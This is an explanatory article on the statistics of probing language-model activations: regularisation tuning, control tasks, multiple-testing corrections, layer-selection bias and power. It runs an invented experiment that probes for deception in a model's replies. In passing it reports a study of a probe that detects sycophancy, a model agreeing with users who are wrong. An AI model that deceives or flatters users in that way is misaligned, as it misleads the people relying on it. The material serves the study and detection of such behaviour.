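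The best λ may differ between folds, which is another reason to rescale the scores before pooling them. The researcher also needs a rule for ties, because the inner accuracy can take only 33 values and several penalties will often share the top score. Varma and Simon broke ties by choosing the stronger shrinkage.

The search for λ uses the labels, so researchers have to repeat it on every shuffle of a permutation test, or the p-value will be too low. Repeating the search makes the p-value valid even without nested cross-validation, but the observed accuracy is still too high as an estimate, so researchers should not compare it with a cut-off meant for untuned probes.

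With ten values of λ, nested cross-validation needs 205 fits for each scenario and layer instead of five. Across all 384 combinations and 999 shuffles, the total is about 79 million. Least-squares ridge reduces the computation because the researcher can decompose each training matrix into its principal directions once and reuse the result for every λ.

### Control tasks and memorisation

A probe can also score well by memorising labels for training inputs that reappear in the test set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, at a time when researchers mostly probed for grammar. The experiments used ELMo, an early language model, and a standard collection of English text with 39,832 training sentences.

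Hewitt and Liang's main task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was given the verb tag, the correct answer for "dog" was "verb" in every sentence. The tags had no connection with grammar, so a probe could only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

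They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or more hidden layers. The table gives accuracy (in per cent) and selectivity (in percentage points) for ELMo's first layer. The third and fourth rows use dropout, which randomly sets part of the probe's input (and, in the MLP, part of its hidden layer) to zero during training. The probes in the last two rows are limited to ten internal dimensions.

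| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, ten dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, ten dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

An accuracy cut-off of 95% would pass all six probes, even though the larger MLPs could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as they predicted real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't make the MLP more selective.

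A penalty on the squared weights worked better in some cases. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigned each vocabulary word to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Without a penalty, a one-layer MLP had an accuracy of 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the accuracies were 90.5% and 84.3%, a selectivity of 6.2. The penalty therefore reduced memorisation much more than real performance, but Hewitt and Liang found no general rule for choosing its strength.

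A control task can detect memorisation that a permutation test misses. In a permutation test on separate, unrelated replies, the labels are shuffled and nothing the probe memorises helps at test time, so held-out accuracy stays around chance. In a control task, the same words appear in the training and test sets, so memorising their labels raises held-out accuracy. The closest equivalent for deception would be to give each template or conversation topic a random label and put examples of it in both training and test folds. A high score would show that the probe can recognise the templates, and that the researcher should keep each one in a single fold.

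### Tuning λ on large language models

Gao and colleagues tested how much the penalty matters for probes on larger models, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and six datasets on topics such as hate speech, sarcasm and factual claims. Their method, RAPTOR, uses logistic regression with a ridge penalty. For each layer, they tried 100 penalty strengths over six orders of magnitude and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. They then refitted the probe on the training and validation examples together and measured its accuracy on a separate test set. The search doesn't inflate the test score because the test examples aren't used to choose the penalty strength.

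On average, this tuning raised accuracy at the best layer (which they also chose on the validation set) by 3.08 percentage points over a fixed, fairly weak penalty. For hate speech on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.9%, but tuning made almost no difference on statements about cities, where most accuracies were near 99%. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.70, the fixed and tuned penalties would lead to different verdicts in 8 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and in each of these only the tuned probe would pass. A probe can therefore fail a cut-off because λ was poorly chosen, even when the signal is present.

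Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 20% of the examples, retrained the probes and measured the cosine similarity between their directions, where 1 means identical up to sign. The median of the layer averages was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for probes with a fixed penalty. A mean-difference probe reached 0.99, but its accuracy at the best layer was 3.96 points lower than RAPTOR's. This fits the ridge algebra, in which a very large λ gives a mean-difference probe that depends little on individual examples but can't suppress noisy directions.

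Differences between probing methods can depend on the split as well as the penalty. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, RAPTOR beat xRFM, a more flexible, non-linear method, by 1.94 points with a random split of the rows. The lead was 0.01 points (95% interval −0.59 to 0.61) with a grouped split, which kept all statements about the same subject together. Both methods scored higher with the grouped split, and xRFM gained more. Leakage would normally raise scores on the random split instead. The matched-pair effect could explain the higher grouped scores if statements about the same subject often had opposite labels.

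On some datasets, Gao and colleagues also used accuracy cut-offs to decide where to steer a model, skipping layers whose validation accuracy was below 0.7 or 0.8. The search over 100 penalties picks the one with the highest validation accuracy, so this accuracy is biased upwards, and weak layers pass the cut-off more often than they should. The bias is small with a large validation set but could matter with a small one.

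The researcher in the invented experiment can't copy this procedure within one scenario. Gao and colleagues used about 16% of each dataset for validation, which would be about six of her 40 replies, too few to tell good penalties from bad ones. She could instead choose one λ using the results on her other 11 scenarios and apply it unchanged to the twelfth. She would then be choosing λ from 440 replies, with none of the 40 used to judge whether the probe passes.

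## Testing many layers and scenarios

The researcher in the invented experiment tests 32 layers in each of 12 scenarios, for 384 tests in all. If no layer carried any information about deception in any scenario, then under the simple null distributions about 15 of her probes would still reach an accuracy of 0.65, about 6 would reach an AUC of 0.70, and about 4 would do both. If cross-validation widens the spread of chance AUCs as much as Hai and Li measured, between 12 and 19 probes would reach an AUC of 0.70 instead of 6.

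If the 384 results were independent and pure noise, the probability that at least one would reach an AUC of 0.70 would be 99.7%. Within a single scenario of 32 layers, it would be 38%. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.092, the best layer's AUC would therefore average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.092, or 0.69.

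### False positives in neighbouring layers

Real layers are far from independent. In most language models, each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the activations at layer 15 closely resemble those at layer 14. The probes at both layers also use the same 40 replies and labels. If the labels happen to correlate with an irrelevant feature of the replies at layer 14, they probably do at layer 15 too.

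Despite this correlation, she should expect about 6 false positives (384 × 0.015), because an expected count is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the tests are related. The correlation does affect where they occur. Suppose the chance scores of neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.95, those of layers two apart 0.95², and so on. The table compares this case with independent layers, using a normal approximation.

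| Chance scores of the 32 layers | Scenarios with at least one false positive | Average number of passing layers in those scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | 1.3 |
| Correlation of 0.95 between neighbours | about 10% | about 5 |

With independent layers, she would see isolated passes scattered over four or five scenarios. With correlated layers, she would typically see no passes in ten or eleven scenarios and a block of several passing layers in the remaining one or two. A block such as layers 14 to 18 in the negotiation scenario would be closer to one result than to five independent ones, so she could easily mistake it for strong evidence that the model represents deception in those layers during negotiations.

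A smooth curve that rises towards the middle layers and then falls is weak evidence on its own, because correlated noise is also smooth. The length of a run of passing layers can still count as evidence if a researcher compares it with what chance produces. She can shuffle the labels many times, record the longest run each time, and check how often it is at least as long as the real one.

Brain researchers had the same problem with neighbouring points in a scan. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues presented a study in which they put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They then tested 8,064 small volumes of the image for activity related to the photographs. At an uncorrected significance level of 0.001, which is strict for a single test, about eight volumes would be expected to pass by chance. Sixteen passed, and several of these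 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. None passed when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. This works however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

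For 384 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/384, or 0.00013. The researcher's accuracy cut-off rises from 0.65 to 0.80, which is 32 correct labels out of 40. Her AUC cut-off rises from 0.70 to about 0.84 by the normal approximation, or just under 0.83 if she allows for the thinner tails of the exact distribution. Many real but moderate signals will miss these cut-offs. Each pair of layer and scenario still counts as one test if a probe has to reach both cut-offs, but as two if either is enough, which brings the total to 768.

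The correction takes no computing time, but it needs accurate p-values far out in the tail, where the simple formulas are least reliable. If cross-validation makes the null distribution 1.2 or 1.3 times as wide, the AUC cut-off should be around 0.9 instead of 0.84. She can avoid guessing the width by using a permutation test, but with $B$ shuffles its lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With 999 shuffles that is 0.001, which is too high for any probe to pass the Bonferroni limit. She would need at least 7,679 shuffles, which means 14.7 million probe fits with five folds.

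Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied networks pretrained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier to recognise emotions from the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, then retrained it on 500 shuffles of the labels. No shuffle matched the real score, so the p-value was 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. That is convincing for a single test but would fail a Bonferroni correction for 26 or more tests.

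Holm's method never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni and can accept more. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% for any correlation between the tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/384, the next with 0.05/383, and so on. She stops at the first one that exceeds its limit and accepts all those before it. With hundreds of tests the gain is small, because even after 50 successes the limit has risen only from 0.00013 to 0.00015.

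### Benjamini–Hochberg

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the more lenient aim of controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The researcher sorts her $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05k/m$. She finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within this limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

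To compare the three methods, suppose she has chosen one layer in advance for each of her 12 scenarios, so she has 12 p-values. The table shows the seven lowest. The other five are 0.17, 0.27, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.88.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
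| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.0380 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |

Seven scenarios pass at the 0.05 level without a correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit but passes because the sixth-smallest is within its limit.

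If there is no signal anywhere, any accepted result is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg gives at most a 5% chance of accepting anything. It becomes more lenient when many results are real. In the full experiment, if 120 of the 384 p-values are below 0.0156, it accepts all 120, and an AUC of 0.70 is again enough to pass. That is reasonable if the aim is a list that is mostly right, but less so if one weak result matters a lot, because strong signals in other scenarios have made it easier for that result to pass.

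The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, probably including the correlation between neighbouring layers. But it applies to the average over many experiments. When false positives occur in blocks, most experiments have none and a few have many. A list of accepted layers also overstates the number of separate findings, since ten neighbouring layers in one scenario may all reflect the same feature.

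This makes Benjamini–Hochberg suitable for screening, where the researcher wants a shortlist to test again on new replies and a few false leads only waste some of her time. To claim that a particular layer carries information about deception in a particular scenario, she needs a method that controls the family-wise error rate. Papers often use Benjamini–Hochberg for the final claim too. Jeon and colleagues made 30 comparisons between fine-tuned pretrained networks and identical networks trained from random weights. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in nine of them, and five remained after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

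### The maximum-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible relation between tests, so it is too strict when 32 layers give nearly the same answer. A maximum-statistic permutation test measures how much the correlation matters:

1. Run the complete cross-validation at all 32 layers with the true labels, and record every score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
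3. Rerun the cross-validation at all 32 layers, and keep only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ highest scores.
5. For each layer, calculate the corrected p-value as before, $(b+1)/(B+1)$, where $b$ is now the number of highest scores that are at least as high as that layer's true score.

Step 2 is essential because shuffling the labels separately for each layer would make the shuffled scores independent, and the test would lose the correlation it is supposed to measure. To cover all 384 tests, she shuffles the labels within each scenario and keeps the highest score across all layers and scenarios.

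If neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.95, the AUC cut-off for one scenario would be about 0.73, compared with 0.77 under a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests. For the whole experiment, it would be about 0.81 instead of 0.84. All four figures use the normal approximation. The test also needs fewer shuffles, because it compares the corrected p-value directly with 0.05. The usual 999 are enough, so the test takes 1.92 million fits instead of 14.7 million.

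Before taking the maximum, a researcher should convert each score to its distance from chance in null standard deviations, so that all the scores have a similar null spread. An AUC of 0.75 from a scenario with 4 deceptive replies among 40 is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance, while 0.70 from a balanced scenario of the same size is 2.2. If she uses raw AUCs, the maximum will usually come from the noisiest scenarios, and the cut-off will be too strict for the others.

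Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used the test to study how Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, represents demographic groups. The groups were defined by six combinations of two attributes, such as race and religion. At each of 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, Robbani calculated how strongly similarity in the groups' survey answers correlated with similarity in their activations. With shuffled groups, the best head often had a high correlation by chance. The 95th percentile of these highest correlations was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the combination of attributes. The highest correlation with the real groups exceeded that percentile for all six combinations.

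Robbani also tested whether the model uses this information by replacing the activations at one layer with activations from a prompt about a different group, then measuring how far the model's answer moved towards that group's real survey answers. Each combination of attributes had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items. The results come from interventions rather than probe accuracy, but they involve the same problem of choosing among 32 layers.

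For groups defined by race and religion, the average shifts at layers 7 and 10 were 0.0030 and 0.0026, but neither passed the maximum-statistic correction. Layer 1 passed with a shift of only 0.0010. The test divides each shift by its standard error, so a small shift that appears in most items can pass when a larger but erratic one fails. For religion and political party, layer 8 passed while larger shifts at layers 11 and 12 failed. Education and income had the largest shift in the study, but no layer passed.

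These passes assume that the 240 items are independent, although each pair of groups appears in 20 of them. When Robbani averaged the results within each pair before testing, which left 12 values, no layer passed the correction for any combination of attributes. The lowest corrected p-value was 0.066. The study is therefore good evidence that the largest raw effect can be the wrong one to report, but not that the smaller effects are real. A researcher has to correct for related examples as well as for the number of layers.

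### Choosing the best layer

Many papers report only the layer with the highest score, which involves two errors. The first is comparing that score with the null distribution of a single test, and the maximum-statistic test corrects this. The second is treating the score as an estimate of how well that layer's probe would do on new examples. This estimate is too high even when the signal is real, just as it is when λ is chosen by its score.

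Jeon and colleagues measured the difference this makes. They took six EEG networks, each in a pretrained version and one with random weights, and tested all twelve on three datasets, which gave 36 combinations. In every combination they trained a probe at each stage of the network. They then compared two ways of choosing the stage to report. One takes the stage with the highest score on the test data. The other takes the stage with the highest score on separate validation data and reports that stage's test score. If $M_s$ is the score at stage $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the stage with the best validation score, the difference is

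$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

The difference in AUC between the two methods averaged 0.034 and was as high as 0.191. A probe that just reached an AUC of 0.70 by the first method would typically score about 0.67 by the second.

The choice also affected a common conclusion in probing papers, that a property is easier to read from a middle layer than from the output. Choosing the best stage on test data will almost always support this conclusion, because that stage can't score lower than the output if the output is among the candidates. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the stage chosen on test data beat the output, but the one chosen on validation data was more than 0.01 worse than the output. For a network called LuMamba, on a dataset of Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls, the stage chosen on test data scored 0.006 above the output, while the one chosen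 on validation data scored 0.139 below it.

Middle-layer peaks remained in 11 combinations, where the chosen stage beat the output by up to 0.202. In the combination with the largest gap, the untrained version of the network had a gap of 0.183, so most of that peak came from the network's design.

The 0.034 only partly measures exaggeration. By definition, $\pi$ can't be negative, so its average would be above zero in any study where the two methods sometimes disagree. It also includes both the amount by which the best test score overstates what the best stage can really do and the loss from sometimes selecting a worse stage on the validation data. That loss can be considerable when there is little validation data. For one network on the Alzheimer's dataset, several stages had nearly the same validation score, and different ones were selected in two runs. The estimated benefit of pretraining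 was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

Most of the average difference comes from the Alzheimer's dataset, which has 159 test recordings from only four people. The published differences average 0.075 for that dataset, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 for the other two, which have 1,152 and 2,600 test recordings. Choosing the best layer on test data is therefore a serious problem with a few dozen independent examples, as in the invented experiment, but a minor one with thousands.

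The attention heads in Robbani's study show a similar drop. For groups defined by age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 when Robbani selected and scored it on the same data, and 0.59–0.63 on held-out data. For race and religion, where the signal was weakest, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.21–0.32.

The most effective remedy is to choose the layer before looking at the scores. In Robbani's intervention experiment, layer 11 had the strongest effect for race and political ideology. Its p-value was 0.066 after correction for picking the best of 32 layers. But Robbani had singled out layer 11 in an analysis of survey answers before running the interventions. As a test of that one layer, the same result had a p-value of 0.002, which survived a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests of this kind.

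The researcher in the invented experiment could choose a layer for each scenario using the other 11, then test only that layer. This leaves 12 tests instead of 384, and the Bonferroni cut-offs fall from 0.84 to 0.74 for AUC and from 0.80 to 0.725 for accuracy. However, she will miss signals that appear at different depths in different scenarios. She could also choose the layer within each scenario by nested cross-validation, but with 32 training replies the choice would often be close to random. Either way, she can publish the scores for all 32 layers so readers can see whether the chosen one is typical.

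### Passing in one scenario, in several or in all

She still has to decide from the 12 results whether the property was found. A common rule is that it counts as found if the probe passes in at least one scenario, or in some minimum number $k$. The table gives the probability of meeting such rules by chance, assuming that the scenarios are independent and the cut-off for a pass is an AUC of 0.70.

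| Layers tested per scenario | False positives per scenario | At least 1 of 12 | At least 2 | At least 4 | Lowest $k$ with a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 1.5% | 17% | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 2 |
| Best of 32, correlation of 0.95 | 10% | 72% | 34% | 2.6% | 4 |
| Best of 32, independent | 38% | 99.7% | 97% | 73% | 8 |

A result such as "the probe passed in four of 12 scenarios" can therefore be strong evidence or none at all, depending on how many layers the researcher tried in each scenario. The independence assumption fails if she trains on 11 scenarios and tests on the twelfth. She can allow for this by shuffling the labels within every scenario, rerunning the whole experiment repeatedly, and counting how many scenarios pass each time.

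Passing a rule with a low false-positive rate shows that there is a signal in at least one scenario, but not that there is a signal in $k$ scenarios. Suppose one scenario contains a very strong signal and the other 11 contain none. With one fixed layer, the strong scenario always passes, and at least one of the others passes by chance 15% of the time. The researcher would then report that the probe works in at least two scenarios when it works in only one.

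Rotem Dror and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2017 paper on comparing language-processing algorithms across many datasets. Researchers often count the datasets on which a new algorithm is significantly better than an old one, and this count tends to be too high. Dror and colleagues replace it with a count that has at most a 5% probability of exceeding the true number of datasets with a real effect. To claim that at least $u$ of $N$ datasets have a real effect, they test the hypothesis that at most $u-1$ do.

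In the version that allows any correlation between datasets, they multiply the $u$-th lowest p-value by $N-u+1$, starting at $u=1$, and stop when the product exceeds 0.05. For the 12 p-values above, the products are 0.006, 0.033, 0.044 and 0.162, so the count is three. Holm's method always gives the same count. If the datasets are independent, they can instead use Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, to combine all the p-values from the $u$-th lowest upwards. This gives a count of five. Simply counting the p-values below 0.05 gives seven.

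Fisher's version gives a higher count because it combines several moderately low p-values, but it doesn't show which five scenarios have the signal. To name specific scenarios, the researcher has to use Holm's method, which identifies only three.

Requiring a pass in all 12 scenarios supports the strongest claim, that the signal is present in every one. This rule needs no correction for multiple scenarios, because if even one scenario has no signal, the probe can pass all 12 only by passing that one by chance, which happens at most 1.5% of the time with a fixed layer. But real signals seldom meet this rule. A signal with an 80% chance of passing each scenario would pass all 12 only 7% of the time.

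Averaging the 12 AUCs at a fixed layer gives a single test and avoids choosing $k$. The null standard deviation of the average is 0.092 divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or 0.027, so an average of 0.545 is significant at the 0.05 level. The test is sensitive to a weak signal that most scenarios share, but it is a poor test of generality because one perfect scenario and 11 at chance would average 0.54, just under that threshold.

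### Choices that no one counts

The 384 tests count only the combinations of layer and scenario. The researcher may also try the last token and the average over tokens, logistic regression and a mean-difference probe, and three random seeds for the folds. That makes 12 versions of each test, or 4,608 tests in total. By chance, 69 of them would reach an AUC of 0.70. If she reports only the best version, readers will see 384 tests at most. Different versions give similar scores, so the inflation is smaller than it would be for 4,608 independent tests, but she can't tell how much smaller without measuring it.

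In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five models list animals and trained probes to detect when a model switches from one category to another, such as from farm animals to sea animals. They probed every second layer at two token positions, just before the switch and at the switch, which produced 146 AUCs. They corrected other layer-by-layer comparisons in the study for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but for the probes they reported the highest AUC across layers. For Gemma-2-9B, this was 0.72 before the switch and 0.87 at the switch.

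Picking the best layer can't explain much of these scores. The probes for each model used 100 lists of up to 200 tokens, which contain thousands of animal names, so chance should move an AUC by only about 0.01. Reporting the best of 20 layers would add about 0.02. Leckie and colleagues also note that the AUC before the switch was similar across layers, which is better evidence of a signal than the highest value. With 40 examples, a best AUC of 0.72 from 20 layers would be almost indistinguishable from noise.

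The number of options a paper compared can be much harder to work out. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The probe used features from several layers at once. They chose the layers by trying combinations of every size and keeping the one with the highest probe accuracy. They describe the search as covering the last 30% of the layers, but the nine layers they chose for the smaller of their two models range from layer 5 to layer 24, so a reader can't tell how many combinations they compared.

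O'Brien and colleagues' probe had an accuracy between 93% and 100% on 400 sets of activations, depending on the dataset and the seed. No search over layers could produce that from noise, because 93% is 17 standard deviations above chance. But the search can distort the ranking of the combinations. At 93% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the top combination may have beaten many others by luck. The reported confidence interval, 90.5% to 95.5%, accounts for the sampling of examples but not for the search.

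Undocumented choices can also affect accuracy more than chance does. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of probe has an accuracy of about 80%. For a simpler probe on the raw activations, the paper reports 100% in one passage and about 60% in another. Both figures are for examples from the same domain as the training data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With a cut-off of 65%, the simpler probe would pass on the first figure and fail on the second.

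The researcher in the invented experiment can include every version she tried in the maximum-statistic test by running all 12 on each shuffle and keeping the highest score. This takes 23 million fits instead of 1.92 million, but it gives a valid p-value for the best version without assuming anything about how similar the versions are. For seeds, she can more simply average over them instead of picking one. She can't include the versions she would have tried if the first ones had failed. She can rule those out only by writing down the layer, token position and type of probe before she sees any scores.

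## Real signals that strict cut-offs miss

Correcting for 384 tests raises the researcher's AUC cut-off from 0.70 to about 0.84. The higher cut-off makes false positives rare but real signals harder to find. The power of an experiment is the probability that a real signal of a given strength reaches the cut-off, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference between two language models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate.

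### Power with 40 examples

Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.75 in one scenario, meaning the AUC it would have on unlimited new replies. On 40 replies, the measured AUC will land somewhere around 0.75. The null variance no longer applies, because once there is a real signal, the spread depends on the shapes of the two score distributions. Hanley and McNeil give the variance for a true AUC of $A$:

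$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+ n_-}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random deceptive replies both outscore a random honest one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that a random deceptive reply outscores both of two random honest ones. The usual approximations are $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which give 0.600 and 0.643 when $A$ is 0.75. With 20 replies of each kind, the variance is (0.188 + 0.713 + 1.527)/400, or 0.0061, and the standard deviation is 0.078. If the scores were bell-shaped, the standard deviation would be 0.077, so the approximation matters little here.

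The original cut-off of 0.70 is 0.64 standard deviations below the true AUC, so the probe passes about 74% of the time. The Bonferroni cut-off (0.8375 before rounding) is 1.12 standard deviations above it, so the probe passes about 13% of the time. The table shows the power for other signals and sample sizes, under the normal approximation and the same correction for 384 tests.

| Test examples | Bonferroni cut-off | Power, true AUC 0.65 | Power, true AUC 0.75 | Power, true AUC 0.85 |
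|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.84 | 2% | 13% | 58% |
| 80 | 0.74 | 8% | 59% | over 99% |
| 160 | 0.67 | 35% | 98% | over 99% |
| 320 | 0.62 | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

For 80% power at a true AUC of 0.75, she needs about 104 examples per scenario.

Low power can also create a misleading pattern. Suppose the probe at one layer has a true AUC of 0.75 in all 12 scenarios. With 40 independent examples in each, it will pass the Bonferroni cut-off in no scenarios about 19% of the time, and in one or two about 61% of the time. If it passes only in negotiations, the researcher might conclude that the model represents deception there but not elsewhere, although the signal is equally strong in every scenario. The scores that pass would average about 0.88, because only scores raised by chance reach the cut-off.

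A researcher can gain power without collecting more data by running fewer tests. With 40 examples and a true AUC of 0.75, the maximum-statistic cut-off of about 0.81 gives 22% power, while testing one preselected layer per scenario gives 53%. This helps only if she picks a good layer. When Hai and Li scanned every layer of two small language models for demographic information, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases, and the last layer was never the best.

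If the cut-off is higher than the true AUC, more data makes a probe less likely to pass. A probe with a true AUC of 0.65 reaches 0.70 about 28% of the time with 40 examples, but only 12% of the time with 160. If the researcher would care about a signal of that strength, a cut-off of 0.70 is too high at any sample size.

### More examples also make a better probe

These calculations assume a fixed probe and vary only the number of replies used to test it. In the invented experiment, more replies would also add training data and so improve the probe.

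Suppose the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and the centres of the deceptive and honest replies are 4.7 standard deviations apart. A probe using exactly the right direction would have an AUC above 0.999. A mean-difference probe trained on 32 replies picks up small errors in thousands of irrelevant dimensions, and its true AUC is about 0.75. With 160 replies, five-fold cross-validation trains each probe on 128 of them, and the true AUC rises to about 0.90.

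The loss may be smaller with real activations, but a probe trained on a few dozen replies could still fail the corrected cut-off most of the time, even if the network separates deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly.

### When only some texts carry the signal

A probe can also score poorly because most of its examples contain nothing to detect. Hai and Li modelled this for probes that look for demographic information. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a marker, such as "man" or "woman", and the rest are neutral. The activations of marked texts form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each group, with centres $s$ standard deviations apart after allowing for correlations between dimensions. The neutral texts form a third cloud with the same spread, centred halfway between the other two, and their labels are random.

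The best possible AUC is then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The first term covers pairs with two marked texts, which the probe separates by the full distance $s$. The second covers pairs with one marked text, which it separates by half that distance. When neither text is marked, the probe does no better than chance. If 30% of the texts have a marker and $s$ is very large, the best AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or 0.755. With fewer than about 23% marked, no probe can reach a true AUC of 0.70, however well the model separates the groups. Hai and Li prove that this limit also applies to non-linear probes.

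To detect the signal, the excess of this AUC over 0.5 has to be large compared with the null standard deviation, which is about $1/\sqrt{3n}$ for $n$ test examples split evenly between the classes. When $s$ is small, the excess is roughly $\alpha s/(2\sqrt\pi)$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives the smallest detectable share:

$$\alpha^*(n) \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt n}$$

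Here $\delta$ is the false-positive rate, $1-\gamma$ is the power, and each $z$ is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two $z$ values add up to 2.49. With $s = 1$ and 1,000 test texts, at least 16% of the texts must contain the signal for the test to detect it at these rates. Detecting a signal present in half that share takes four times as many texts.

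This formula for weak signals fails for strong ones, because the AUC can't keep rising with $s$. For large $s$, the limit is approximately $(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})/\sqrt{3n}$, which doesn't depend on $s$. With $s = 10$ and 300 texts, the weak-signal formula gives 3%, but the true limit is about 9%.

### Underpowered or unbiased

Suppose an auditor has 100 sentences, only ten of which mention a person's gender, and the model separates the two genders perfectly in those ten. The best probe would average an AUC of 0.595. The 5% cut-off for 100 balanced examples is also 0.595, so even that probe fails half the time. A failure doesn't show whether the model lacks gender information or the test was too small, so the auditor should report that the test was underpowered.

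With about 230 sentences, the best probe would pass 80% of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost always pass. A failure on 1,000 sentences is good evidence against a strong signal, provided the probe has enough training data. The same failure is weak evidence against a signal with $s = 1$, because the best AUC is then 0.527 and the auditor would need about 2,700 sentences to detect it. Hai and Li therefore have the auditor choose, before collecting data, the smallest separation that matters. If the sample is large enough to detect that separation and the probe fails, the auditor can report that there is no linear signal of that size. A cross-validated AUC needs about twice as many examples because of the 1.4 multiplier in their calibrated test.

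### How well the model fits

Hai and Li tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for gender, race, religion and age, which gave 24 combinations of model and bias dimension. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24. When only 30% of 300 sentences had one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. They then tested nine different shares of marked sentences. The predicted curves had a median error of 0.015 and a maximum error of 0.048.

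This close fit is weak evidence for the Gaussian assumptions. The measured separations were between 8.3 and 39.8, and above about 6.6 the formula is almost identical to $\tfrac12 + \alpha(2-\alpha)/2$, which doesn't depend on $s$. Clouds of any shape would give the same curve if they didn't overlap and the neutral texts lay between them. A few paraphrased sentences give a more demanding test, because rewording the templates cut the separation for gender in Qwen from 8.3 to 2.8, where the shape of the clouds matters. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.977 there, and the measured value was 0.984.

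Ordinary neutral texts do carry some information, contrary to the formula's assumption. A probe trained only on sentences with gender markers partly separated neutral sentences about stereotypically male jobs from those about stereotypically female jobs, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect the main experiment because its neutral sentences had random labels. In a natural dataset, the labels may follow the stereotypes, and a probe can then score above the formula's limit.

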